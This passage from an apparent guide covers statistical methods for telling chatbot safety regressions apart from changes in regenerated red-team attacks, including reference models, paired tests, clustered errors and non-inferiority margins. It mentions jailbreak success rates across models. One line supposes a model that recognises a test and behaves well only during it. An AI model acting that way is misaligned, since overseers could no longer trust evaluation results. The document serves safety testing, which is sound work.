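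A *reference model*, which stays unchanged from one evaluation to the next, helps separate the two changes. The attack success rate against it would rise in April in the opening example and stay level in the second case. In the three-part sum, the anchors estimate the model change, the reference model estimates the attack change, and the remainder is the interaction. This works only if the reference model responds to the new attacks roughly as version A would.

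A reference model may not respond to a change in the attacks the way the target does. In Franco's tests, attacks that asked for help with exploiting software flaws succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. If a team used Opus 4.8 as the only reference for a Fable model, and the April generator wrote more such requests, the reference's rate would rise while the target's didn't. The team would think the attacks had become stronger against its own model too, and could dismiss a real regression elsewhere. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 reconstructed attacks on ten models, and even the strongest exceeded a 90% success rate on at most eight of them.

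The reference models should also include one that is about as hard to attack as the target. In the replays by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but never on Opus 4.5. Both kinds of attack work on a weak reference model, so its results may hardly differ between them. A very resistant model separates them clearly, but its results can't show whether ordinary attacks have improved slightly. With two or three reference models of different strength, the team can see whether attacks improved at all levels of strength.

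Freezing the generator keeps the attack process constant while the prompts vary, but a frozen generator may suddenly stop being useful. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* found that attack success falls gradually while the target is less capable than the strongest attacker, and rapidly once the target is more capable. A team could get informative scores for several versions and then see almost every attack fail. The scores are also misleading if the developer has trained the chatbot against the generator, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

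When the generator does need replacing, the team can avoid changing the chatbot in the same month. In April it keeps version A and runs both generators against it, getting 12% with the old one and 17% with the new one. In May it introduces version B and gets 18% with the new generator. The April test is the *overlapping evaluation* that links the two series of scores. Statisticians link two versions of a price index in much the same way, by calculating both for one period.

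The overlap shows that the new generator adds five points against version A, but it may not add five against version B. Subtracting five points from every later score to make it comparable with March would therefore be risky. Small errors also accumulate if the team links its scores many times. This design would still catch the regression in the second case, because the new generator would score 12% against A in April and 18% against B in May.

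### Anchors age too

Ulurmak and Kurban, whose survey covers 373 studies of evaluation and safety, recommend that a test programme combine stable anchors, regularly refreshed items that developers can't see in advance, dated releases, and occasional checks by people or against the task itself. They warn that replacing items makes scores hard to compare over time unless the programme keeps its rules for generating items, its calibration of their difficulty, and its anchors. They base this recommendation on the literature and haven't tested it on a series of model versions.

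*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) illustrates what the stable part can contribute. It used a fixed set of harmful prompts in two phases, covering eight model releases. In the first phase, every model gave more harmful replies to text-only prompts than to prompts with images. In the second, the difference depended on the model, and the two kinds of prompt succeeded almost equally often against GPT-5. New attacks can't explain the shift, because both phases used the same prompts.

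Anchors are a fixed set, so they go stale like any other. Ulurmak and Kurban acknowledge that a test free of contamination today may be contaminated tomorrow. Keeping the anchors private slows contamination but does not prevent it.

Stale anchors can make a regression in the model look like an increase in attack strength. Suppose version B is four points worse than A against every kind of attack, but the developers have patched enough of the anchor prompts to hold the anchor score at 12%. The score on the regenerated set, which is no harder than before, rises to 16%. The team sees that only the score on new attacks has worsened and concludes that the attacks have become stronger. A reference model would correct the mistake, since its score on the regenerated set wouldn't have risen.

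The team can also check the anchors directly. In March it could generate two batches from the same run, confirm that they are equally hard for version A, then use one every month and keep the other in reserve. If a later version does much better on the monthly batch than on the reserve, the monthly batch is no longer a reliable anchor. The team can then replace it, running the old and new batches side by side on one unchanged version. The reserve should be used rarely, because each use makes it slightly less useful as a check. Neither batch will contain techniques that attackers invented after March, so the refreshed items are still necessary.

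### From the pattern of results to the likely cause

In the table below, "old attacks" are the March prompts or the anchors, and "unchanged models" are version A or the reference models. For adaptive attacks, "old attacks" are fresh attacks from the old generator, and "new attacks" are fresh attacks from the new one. The table applies when the judge, budget and settings are the same throughout and the differences are too large to be due to chance.

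| B compared with A on old attacks | B compared with A on new attacks | New attacks on unchanged models | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Succeed more often | Stronger attacks | Whether the higher rate is acceptable for either version |
| Same | Same | Succeed less often | Weaker attacks | Whether the attack writer now refuses or softens requests |
| Worse | Worse | Succeed equally often | Safety regression | Which goals account for it |
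| Same | Worse | Succeed equally often | Regression that only new attacks reach | Which new techniques work on B |
| Better | Same | Any result | Contamination or a narrow patch | New prompts that use the old techniques |
| Better | Better | Succeed more often | A safer model facing stronger attacks | Nothing urgent, even if the overall score rose |
| Better | Worse | Any result | A patch for old attacks and a new weakness | Fresh adaptive attacks on both versions |
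| Worse | Same | Any result | A lapsed fix for an old technique | Whether the new generator still uses that technique |
| Same | Not tested | Not tested | Undetermined if the score on new attacks rose | Version A on the new attacks |

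## Which statistical test fits regenerated attacks?

The obvious way to check whether the rise from 12% to 18% is real is to compare March and April as if they were two opinion polls. The calculation starts from the *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance alone produces. For the difference between two independent rates it is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 500 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 500) = 0.0225, or 2.25 points.

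The six-point rise is 2.67 times its standard error (z = 2.67). If the two true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 8 of 1,000 comparisons (p ≈ 0.008). This is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the rise is statistically significant.

This result supports only the claim that April's attacks succeed more often against version B than March's did against version A. The formula uses only the two success rates and the two sample sizes, so z is the same whether the rate rose because the attack generator got stronger or because the chatbot got weaker. A small p-value may even mislead, because readers can easily take "significant" to mean "the new version is worse".

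### Both versions on the April prompts

In the first crossed comparison, where both versions faced the same attacks, the April prompts succeeded 85 times against version A and 90 times against version B. Suppose the results match up like this:

| | Succeeds against B | Fails against B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds against A | 70 | 15 |
| Fails against A | 20 | 395 |

McNemar's test uses only the 35 prompts on which the versions disagree. If the versions are equally safe, each disagreement is as likely to go against A as against B. The test statistic is (20 − 15)² / (20 + 15) = 0.71, which gives p ≈ 0.40. Equally safe versions would often produce a split this uneven, so chance could explain the gap.

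The same test gives a very different result when only version B is weak against the new attacks. In that case, the April prompts succeed 60 times against A and 90 times against B. If 45 succeed only against B and 15 only against A, the statistic is 15 and p is about 0.0001.

The team also needs to know how large the difference might be. With b prompts that succeed only against B, c that succeed only against A, and n prompts in all, the standard error of the difference is

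√[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n].

With 20 disagreements in one direction and 15 in the other among 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 1.3 points in B's favour to 3.3 points against it. A team that treated 17% and 18% as independent rates would get a standard error of 2.4 points. If it used separate prompts for each version, it would need about four times as many prompts per version to match the paired precision.

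Much of the current advice on such calculations builds on or argues with *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which explains why pairing helps. Some questions are easy for nearly every model and others are hard. If two models get different questions, one may happen to get more of the easy ones, which adds noise to the difference between their scores. Giving both models the same questions removes this noise. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference (the square of its standard error) by 2 Cov(A, B)/n, where the covariance measures how far the models agree on which questions are hard. Miller calls this a "free" reduction and recommends pairing whenever two models can be given the same questions.

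*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run has also made it worse, a problem much like regression testing. In one case, compression lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so a drop this large was very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.00002). With an unpaired standard error of about 0.44 points, the same drop would have been of borderline significance.

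They also ran the unchanged model twice with identical settings, and 1.3% of the scores flipped between right and wrong. So even a model compared with itself will show some disagreements. They are evidence of a regression only if more scores change from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version of the test because they only want to know whether the new model is worse. For the museum's chatbot, the test gives the probability that 20 or more of 35 fair coin tosses would go against B, which is 25%. They also suggest removing questions whose results never change, since running them adds no information about the difference. Doing this with attacks is risky, as with OpenAI's trimmed StrongReject set, because the removed prompts may be the ones that would reveal a new weakness.

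A total can also hide a regression that affects only one kind of goal. Suppose the 500 prompts cover ten kinds of goal, and among those seeking staff phone numbers, eight succeed only against B and none only against A. The remaining disagreements are 12 against B and 15 against A, so the total is still 20 to 15 and looks harmless. The probability of a split of eight to none by chance is 1 in 256 for one kind of goal, or roughly 4% for at least one of ten. Kübler and colleagues propose a "max drop" test, which takes the group with the largest decline relative to its standard error and simulates how large the largest decline would be by chance. Their pooled test, which adds up all the disagreements, is better at finding a small decline that affects every group.

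### Five wordings of one goal

McNemar's test treats the 35 disagreements as independent, but they may not be. If the team's 500 prompts are five wordings each of 100 goals, a version that gives away the quiz answer to one wording will probably give it away to the others. In the extreme case, the 20 prompts that succeed only against B are all the wordings of four goals, and the 15 that succeed only against A are all the wordings of three. The evidence is then four goals against three, and the true standard error is 2.6 points instead of 1.2.

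Statisticians call such related observations a *cluster*. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which the team can calculate for a paired comparison as follows:

1. For each prompt, subtract A's result from B's, which gives 1, 0 or −1.
2. Subtract the average of these differences from each one.
3. Add up the results within each goal, and square each goal's total.
4. Add the squares, take the square root, and divide by the number of prompts.

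If the results for different wordings of a goal are independent, the clustered standard error is about the same as the ordinary one. If the wordings always give the same result, each goal counts as a single observation. Miller compared the two standard errors on real results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

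Accounting for the clustering of successes within goals also weakens the naive result. In the earlier example, March's 60 successes fell on 45 goals (say 30 once and 15 twice) and April's 90 fell on 30 goals (say three times each). If each month's goals are a fresh sample, the standard error of the six-point difference rises from 2.25 to 3.1 points and p rises from 0.008 to about 0.054, so the increase is no longer significant at the 5% level.

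Repeated replies to one prompt form a cluster too. If the team sends each prompt ten times, it has 5,000 replies but only 500 prompts. Miller advises averaging the scores for each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages. Lowering the model's randomness setting to get steadier results is a bad substitute, because it changes the model under test and can make the results differ more from prompt to prompt.

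A *bootstrap over goals* is an alternative to the formula. The team draws 100 goals at random from its 100, allowing repeats, and includes all the prompts for each drawn goal with both versions' results. It calculates the difference between the versions, repeats this thousands of times, and uses the middle 95% of the differences as its interval. Resampling single prompts would ignore the clustering of prompts within goals.

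The formula and the bootstrap both need a fair number of clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with maths problems that a program generates from templates, much as a template-based attack generator produces attacks. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time. A bootstrap over templates raised this to 85%, and with fifty templates its intervals contained the true score 97% of the time.

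If V problems share each template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, clustering multiplies the standard error by roughly √(1 + (V − 1)ρ). Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from earlier data on other templates, and correcting for it brought the intervals' coverage back to between 93% and 98% for single attempts. The same correction fell well short for scores that count a success in any of 16 attempts, which should worry teams that report attack success rates that way. Clustering doesn't always matter this much, since the typical correlation was only about 0.03 on a programming test where the clusters were software repositories.

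For regenerated attacks, the largest cluster is the generation run. All 500 April prompts share one random seed, one attack writer and one set of instructions. A test on those prompts can show that B is worse than A against that run, but a single run can't show how much the gap would change in another.

### A model with a term for the generation run

With several runs, a team can estimate all these influences together in a *mixed-effects logistic model*. The model works with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that an attack succeeds. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, but log-odds have no limits, so effects can simply add up:

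log-odds of success = α + β·B + run + goal + (B × run)

Here B is 1 for attacks on version B and 0 for attacks on version A.

| Term | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| α | How often an average attack succeeds against version A |
| β | The average gap between B and A across generation runs |
| run | How much stronger or weaker one run's attacks are than average |
| goal | How much easier or harder one goal is than average |
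| B × run | How far the gap between the versions in one run differs from the average gap |

If β is above zero, it measures the safety regression. The run term captures changes in the attacks, and the B × run term captures weaknesses that only some runs reach. For a release decision in April, the relevant figure is the gap on current attacks, which is β plus April's B × run term. A rise from 12% to 18% on the same attacks multiplies the odds by about 1.6, a log-odds gap of 0.48 if the model leaves out the goals. If the team has several wordings per goal or several replies per prompt, the model needs a further term for the prompt.

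The goal terms are *random effects*. The model treats the goals' difficulties as scattered around an average and estimates how widely they scatter, rather than estimating each goal's difficulty in isolation. The run terms can be random effects too once there are enough runs. Two runs, March and April, are too few to estimate how much runs usually vary, so the team should treat the difference between them as an ordinary fixed term.

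No such model can separate version effects from run effects in the original data. If version A faced only the March run and version B only the April run, the version and the run changed together, so any split of the rise between β and the run term fits equally well. Software may still print an estimate. A conventional fit will tend to set the variation between runs to zero and attribute the whole rise to version B. A Bayesian fit will split the rise in a way that depends on the analyst's prior assumptions about how much runs vary.

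Red teamers already use models of this kind to estimate fixed effects such as attack strategy. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted one with random effects for prompts and participants. Prompts varied far more than participants, with standard deviations of 1.92 and 0.66 in log-odds. If a typical prompt succeeds 12% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation stronger succeeds about 48% of the time. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) fitted a Bayesian version to data from 363 prompts and 18 raters, with interactions that let the gap between models depend on the language and on whether the prompt included images. Neither model includes a term for the generation run, which a team with regenerated attacks would have to add.

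NIST gave this approach official support in February 2026 by publishing *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. According to NIST's summary announcement, *New Report*, evaluators often confuse two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the choice of questions adds variation, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

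For an anchor set, a team may only want to know whether these particular attacks work better on B than on A, in which case its intervals only need to account for randomness in the replies. With a regenerated set, the team cares about all the attacks the generator could have written, so its intervals must also account for the choice of prompts.

NIST tested mixed-effects models on results from 22 language models and found that this method gave similar estimates to simple averages, with narrower intervals. Mixed-effects models require more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check. They can also separate differences between questions from inconsistent replies to the same question. For attacks, this would show whether an 18% success rate comes from a few prompts that nearly always work or from many that work occasionally.

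*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the error bars and t-tests Miller recommends are a good start but need too much data. Its rule of thumb is 20 to 30 results per group, which expensive tests of AI agents often can't supply. It also argues that clustered standard errors don't describe several levels of grouping at once, such as replies within prompts within goals within categories.

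Their hierarchical Bayesian models use *partial pooling*, in which each group's estimate also uses data from the other groups. If the museum's team has only six prompts about phone numbers and four succeed, the model will pull the 67% towards the rate for other goals. That usually improves the estimate, since four successes in six could easily be luck. But it could also understate a real new weakness that affects only phone numbers, so a team should also look at the raw counts.

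Luettgau and colleagues give worked examples that don't always show the benefit they describe. They estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 44% to 49%, and warn that the ordinary standard error is much narrower. But a range of one standard error either side of an estimate is only about half as wide as a 95% interval. The ordinary 95% interval would be 44% to 50%, almost the same as theirs, because there are so many questions. Partial pooling matters mainly for small groups.

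### Small samples and rates near zero

The interval of 1.96 standard errors either side assumes that estimates scatter in a bell curve around the true value, which the central limit theorem guarantees for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred results. In their simulations with 100 independent results, 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. When questions were clustered, the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends also failed in small samples.

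For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that is compatible with the result, instead of adding a margin on either side of the observed rate. The Bayesian interval treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at first, then updates on the data. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

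| Successes | Bell curve | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 500 | 9.2% to 14.8% | 9.4% to 15.1% | 9.3% to 15.2% | 9.4% to 15.1% |
| 2 of 20 | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% | 3.0% to 30.4% |
| 0 of 500 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 0.7% | 0% to 0.7% |

The choice makes little difference for the team's total of 500 prompts, but it matters in two cases. For a single kind of goal with 20 prompts, the bell curve allows a negative success rate. When no attack works on a well-defended model, the bell curve implies complete certainty that the success rate is zero.

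Kaur also quantifies how weak a clean result is as evidence. If a model's true rate of harmful replies is 1 in 1,000, a test with 313 prompts will find none 73% of the time. A quick upper limit for zero successes in n attempts is 3/n (the "rule of three"), so zero in 500 means the rate is probably below 0.6%.

Comparisons are just as weak when success rates are near zero. If no April prompt succeeds against A and four succeed against B, the exact one-sided test gives p = 1/16, or about 0.06. Rerunning those four prompts several times on both versions, and counting only the new replies, would give better evidence.

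Experts disagree about how to analyze small paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that allows for the correlation between the two versions' results. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons with 15 to 100 items and found that an older method by Bonett and Price was more reliable than this model in the worst cases and much faster. The older method adds one to the count of each of the two kinds of disagreement before calculating the interval. For p-values, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and so is less cautious than the exact test.

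These methods suit adaptive attacks, where the team can pair results only by goal. In the earlier example with 100 goals, the generator achieved ten goals only against B and four only against A. The usual McNemar formula gives p = 0.11, the exact test 0.18 and the mid-p version 0.12. None of these establishes a difference between A and B, and the Bonett-Price interval is wide, running from 1.7 points in B's favour to 13.5 points against it.

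Experts also disagree about the bootstrap. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages, because the standard formulas work when there are enough questions. Bowyer and colleagues found it unreliable in small samples, and Arawjo strongly advises against it with fewer than 100 items. A bootstrap over goals has only as many independent items as there are goals, so a team with 30 goals should be wary of it no matter how many prompts it sends.

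### Showing that there is no regression

A result of p = 0.40 on McNemar's test does not show that version B is as safe as version A, because a test with very few prompts would almost never detect a regression. If teams treated such results as evidence of equal safety, the least careful team would approve the most releases.

A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the team chooses a *margin*, the largest increase in the attack success rate that it would accept. It then approves the new version only if the data rule out a larger increase.

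Suppose the museum's team sets a margin of three points. On the April prompts, B is one point worse than A, with a paired standard error of 1.2 points. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, or 2.9 points, so B just passes. Without pairing, the upper limit would be about 5 points and B would fail. If the disagreements clustered in seven goals, as in the extreme case above, the upper limit would be 5.3 points and B would also fail. With a margin of two points, B would fail under all three analyses, even though none of them finds a significant regression.

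The choice of rule can greatly affect how often a model with a regression is approved. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulated a new model that was better than the old one on 31 of 32 parts of a test and worse on one, by slightly more than the allowed margin. With 512 results for each part, a rule that released any model without significant evidence of harm approved it in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required every part to pass a non-inferiority test approved it in 2.6%. The simulation shows the first rule at its worst, since harm so close to the margin is very hard to detect. The second rule rejects safe models more often as the number of parts grows, because a safe model can fail any part by chance.

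*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), a study of programs that write software tests, distinguishes equivalence from a failure to detect an effect. In one experiment, it set a two-point margin in advance and called two methods equivalent only if the whole interval lay within two points of zero. An earlier experiment had no margin, so for intervals that included zero, the paper reports only that it detected no effect.

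Luettgau and colleagues use a different rule, which seems unsafe for release decisions. They treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies within the wider one. Suppose 85 of 500 attacks succeed against version A, and 2 of 20 succeed against version B. The Bayesian interval is about 14% to 21% for A and 3% to 30% for B. Under this rule, the versions would count as equivalent, although B's true rate could be well above A's. Testing B with fewer attacks makes this result more likely, because it widens B's interval.

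The rule can also miss a clear regression. If 60 of the April prompts succeed against A and 90 against B, the separate intervals overlap slightly at about 15%, which counts as inconclusive. The paired test on the same results gives p ≈ 0.0001. The problem is the rule rather than the Bayesian model, which can also give an interval for the difference between the versions that a team can compare with its margin.

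A margin also needs a fixed point of comparison. If each version only has to be within three points of the one before, five releases in a row could each be two points worse and still pass, given enough prompts, leaving the chatbot ten points less safe than when it started. The team should therefore keep an older version and test each new one against it too.

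## How many attacks and generation runs are enough?

All 500 April prompts come from one generation run, so they can't show how the gap between the two versions would change in another run. Generating 5,000 prompts in that run wouldn't help, just as polling ten times as many people in one town doesn't show how the next town will vote.

In any one run, a version's success rate is its long-run average plus three disturbances:

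- *run strength*, with standard deviation σ_run, which moves the rates of all versions together
- *model-by-run deviation*, with standard deviation σ_mix, which affects one version in that run only
- *sampling error*, which comes from having only n prompts

If the team tests each version on R runs of n prompts, the variance of the difference between the versions is

separate runs: (2σ_run² + 2σ_mix² + s/n) / R

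shared runs: (2σ_mix² + s′/n) / R

Here s is the sum of p(1 − p) for versions A and B, and s′ is the smaller paired quantity, (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)². Using the same runs for both versions removes the effect of run strength, because run strength shifts both versions' results alike. Adding prompts shrinks only the sampling term.

The following figures are assumptions for the invented team. Run strength has a standard deviation of 4 points and the model-by-run deviation is 1 point for each version. Each run has 500 prompts, and the true rate rises from 12% to 15%, with 25 prompts succeeding only against B and 10 only against A. The standard errors are then

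separate runs: √(32 + 2 + 4.7) ≈ 6.2 points

shared runs: √(2 + 1.4) ≈ 1.8 points

On these assumptions, the original rise from 12% to 18% is less than one standard error, and its p-value increases from 0.008 to about 0.34. The table gives the standard error in percentage points for other ways of allocating the prompts.

| Attacks on each version | Separate runs | Shared runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 500 prompts | 6.2 | 1.8 |
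| One run of 5,000 prompts | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| Ten runs of 50 prompts | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Ten runs of 500 prompts | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Splitting the same 500 prompts over ten runs helps more than writing ten times as many in one run. (This assumes that short runs produce attacks as good as those from long runs, which isn't true of a generator that improves its attacks as it goes.)

To detect a true regression of 3 points with 80% power at the 5% level, the team needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × SE² / 3² runs, where SE is the standard error for one run. That is 34 runs per version if each version has its own runs, and 3 if the versions share them. Three shared runs are enough only if the team already knows how much runs vary. If it has to estimate that variation from the same runs, it needs five or six. Versions can't share adaptive attacks in this way because each search produces its own prompts, so these attacks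 need a number of runs closer to that for separate runs.

Version B also fails the non-inferiority test from the last section when the test covers all the attacks the generator might write. The standard error is then 1.8 points and the upper limit is about 4 points, which exceeds the three-point margin. The earlier upper limit of 2.9 points applied only to April's attacks.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found the same kind of limit in tests that a language model scores. Judges differ in how they rate particular systems, and adding questions doesn't reduce the error this causes. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, two judges with 30 questions reached a reliability of 0.75, as did one judge with 77. A single judge couldn't reach 0.80 with any number of questions. When the attack set changes at every evaluation, a generation run acts like a single judge.

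### Measuring the variation between runs

Four points is a plausible figure, but not a safe one to borrow. One of the document-planting attacks described earlier varied by 4.24 points, the suites that Gupta and colleagues generated with Bloom mostly varied little, and the average in *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* was 7.1 points in much smaller tests. A team can measure its own generator by regenerating attacks against a model that doesn't change:

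1. Generate ten attack sets with the same configuration and different random seeds, and run version A on all of them.
2. Calculate the variance of the ten success rates. If their standard deviation is 4.4 points, the variance is about 19.
3. Subtract the sampling variance, 0.12 × 0.88 / 500, which is about 2 in squared points. The remaining 17 is σ_run² + σ_mix².
4. Run a second unchanged model, preferably an earlier version of the chatbot, on the same ten sets and calculate the variance of the ten differences. If it is 3.4, subtract the paired sampling variance of 1.4 and halve the rest, which gives σ_mix² = 1.
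5. Subtract this from 17, which leaves σ_run² = 16, or a standard deviation of 4 points.

Regenerating the attack set three times is a useful check, but it gives a poor estimate of how much the rate varies between runs. If three rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 2 to 25. With ten rates and the same standard deviation, the range is roughly 3 to 7. Ten runs in one afternoon will also miss changes from month to month, such as an update to the attack writer.

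Caching can also spoil the measurement. Anand's repeated requests went through a gateway that stored earlier replies, so at first 99.8% of the repeats were byte-identical and the random variation looked like zero. Anand also entered some systems in the test more than once with the same configuration, so that any difference between the copies had to be noise. A museum team could do the same by comparing version A with itself and counting how often its test reports a regression.

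Once a team has these figures, it can project the error of a planned test before running it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) did this from pilot studies and found that one or two factors usually caused most of the variance, while repeating the same request mattered much less. It advises treating these projections as a diagnosis, not a rule, because they depend on what went into the pilot.

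Repeating requests removes a larger share of the noise from a comparison of two models on the same questions than from one model's score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in such paired comparisons, randomness in the replies usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest significant difference was about 8 points with pairing alone and 2 to 4 points when each model's replies were also averaged. For single-model scores, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated scores on the same coding problem, which implies that endless repetition would cut a score's standard error by at most 23%, and for some models by less than 3%. Differences in difficulty between problems remain in a single model's score but largely cancel in a paired difference,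 where the randomness of the replies therefore makes up more of the remaining noise. For the invented team, repetition could reduce only the 1.4 in the shared-run calculation, not the 2.

### What a clean result proves

If none of the 500 prompts works, the strength of that evidence depends on how often an unsafe model would fail. Kaur measures this with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable, so a ratio of 1 means the result is not evidence either way.

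Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful replies to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. With 520 prompts, the size of the public collection AdvBench, the unsafe model is (0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77 times as likely as the acceptable one to give no harmful replies. If someone initially thought a model was equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, seeing no harmful replies would lower their probability that it is unsafe from 50% to 44%, so the result is almost no evidence that the model is acceptable.

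A clean result is much stronger evidence when the failure rates being compared are higher. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 clean replies are about 14 times as likely from the acceptable model. Kaur also calculates the risk of *false certification*, which is the chance that a model with a given harm rate passes the test without a single failure. At a rate of 1%, 299 prompts keep this risk below 5%, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Keeping it below 5% takes 2,995 prompts at a rate of 0.1%, and almost 30,000 at 0.01%. Comparing two versions is harder still. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes 3,679 prompts for each version, without pairing.

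Better attacks can reduce these numbers, but only if they distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. The procedure in Kaur's earlier example succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones, so one failed attempt raises the odds of safety ninefold. AdvBench-style prompts, at the rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, would need about 4,400 clean replies to raise the odds as much. If the procedure instead succeeded 85% of the time against safe models, one failed attempt would raise the odds only 1.5-fold, and five would raise them 7.6-fold, still less than one failure of the original procedure.

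A tester has to know both rates to use such figures. Kaur recommends measuring the rate against unsafe models on a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the harmful capability. The rate against acceptable models is harder to establish, since the tester must first be sure that a model is acceptable.

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, and in red teaming they often aren't:

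- Prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction makes 520 prompts worth about 150.
- In an adaptive campaign each attempt depends on the previous replies, so an expert who makes a hundred attempts has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or seed and no shared knowledge.
- A model that recognises the test may behave well throughout it, in which case its replies all reflect a single decision.
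- Prompts from one generation run share its strength. If the attack writer softened its requests that day, 500 clean replies are mostly evidence about the attack writer.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* about auditors who choose each test case based on earlier results. Passing such an audit shows only that this auditor's strategy didn't find a failure. It is evidence of general robustness only if the strategy would eventually find any failure that exists. In their simulations, auditors with simple strategies fixed in advance often passed systems that the researchers had given a weakness.

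### Twenty kinds of harm

Suppose the team tests 20 categories of harm separately, and each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If nothing has changed, the team should expect an average of one false alarm per release, or twelve over a year of monthly releases. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given release is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. But categories that share a generation run are not independent, so the false alarms may cluster in some months.

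The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 categories needs a p-value below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at a release below 5%, but a regression that the original test would have caught 80% of the time is now caught only 37% of the time. *Holm's method* is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Holm's method in a tool for regression-testing AI agents.

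The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* limits the expected share of alarms that are false. Suppose the five smallest of the 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.012, and the rest are large. Holm's method flags one category and Benjamini–Hochberg flags all five. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends Benjamini–Hochberg for exploratory work, so it suits a team deciding which categories to investigate.

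Another way to keep the correction small is to decide in advance which few comparisons matter most. *SafeStart* (2026) did this in testing whether language models become less safe when an operator switches off some of their components to save computing. It named three primary comparisons for each of three models and reported the others as secondary. One primary comparison was between the reduced model and the original, and for that one it applied Holm's method across the three models.

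For a release decision, retesting is probably better than any of these corrections. The team flags every category that fails at the 5% level, then tests those categories again with a new generation run. A category that hasn't regressed fails both tests 0.25% of the time, the same rate as under Bonferroni. But if each test catches a regression 80% of the time, both catch it 64% of the time, compared with 37% under Bonferroni. This adds about one extra category test per release. The retest needs a new generation run because reusing the same attacks could reproduce the same false alarm.

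### Looking at every release

Repeated checks also cause false alarms within a single category. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value as results come in, and stops when it looks significant, is certain to find a "significant" result eventually, even if nothing has changed.

*Testing by betting* avoids this. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets only on prompts that succeed against one version and not the other. Each time, the gambler stakes half the money on the prompt having succeeded against B. The money grows by half if it did and falls by half if it succeeded against A instead. When the versions are equally safe, every bet is a fair coin toss, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching £20. The team can therefore check after every prompt and raise an alarm at £20, while keeping the risk of a false alarm within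 that 5%.

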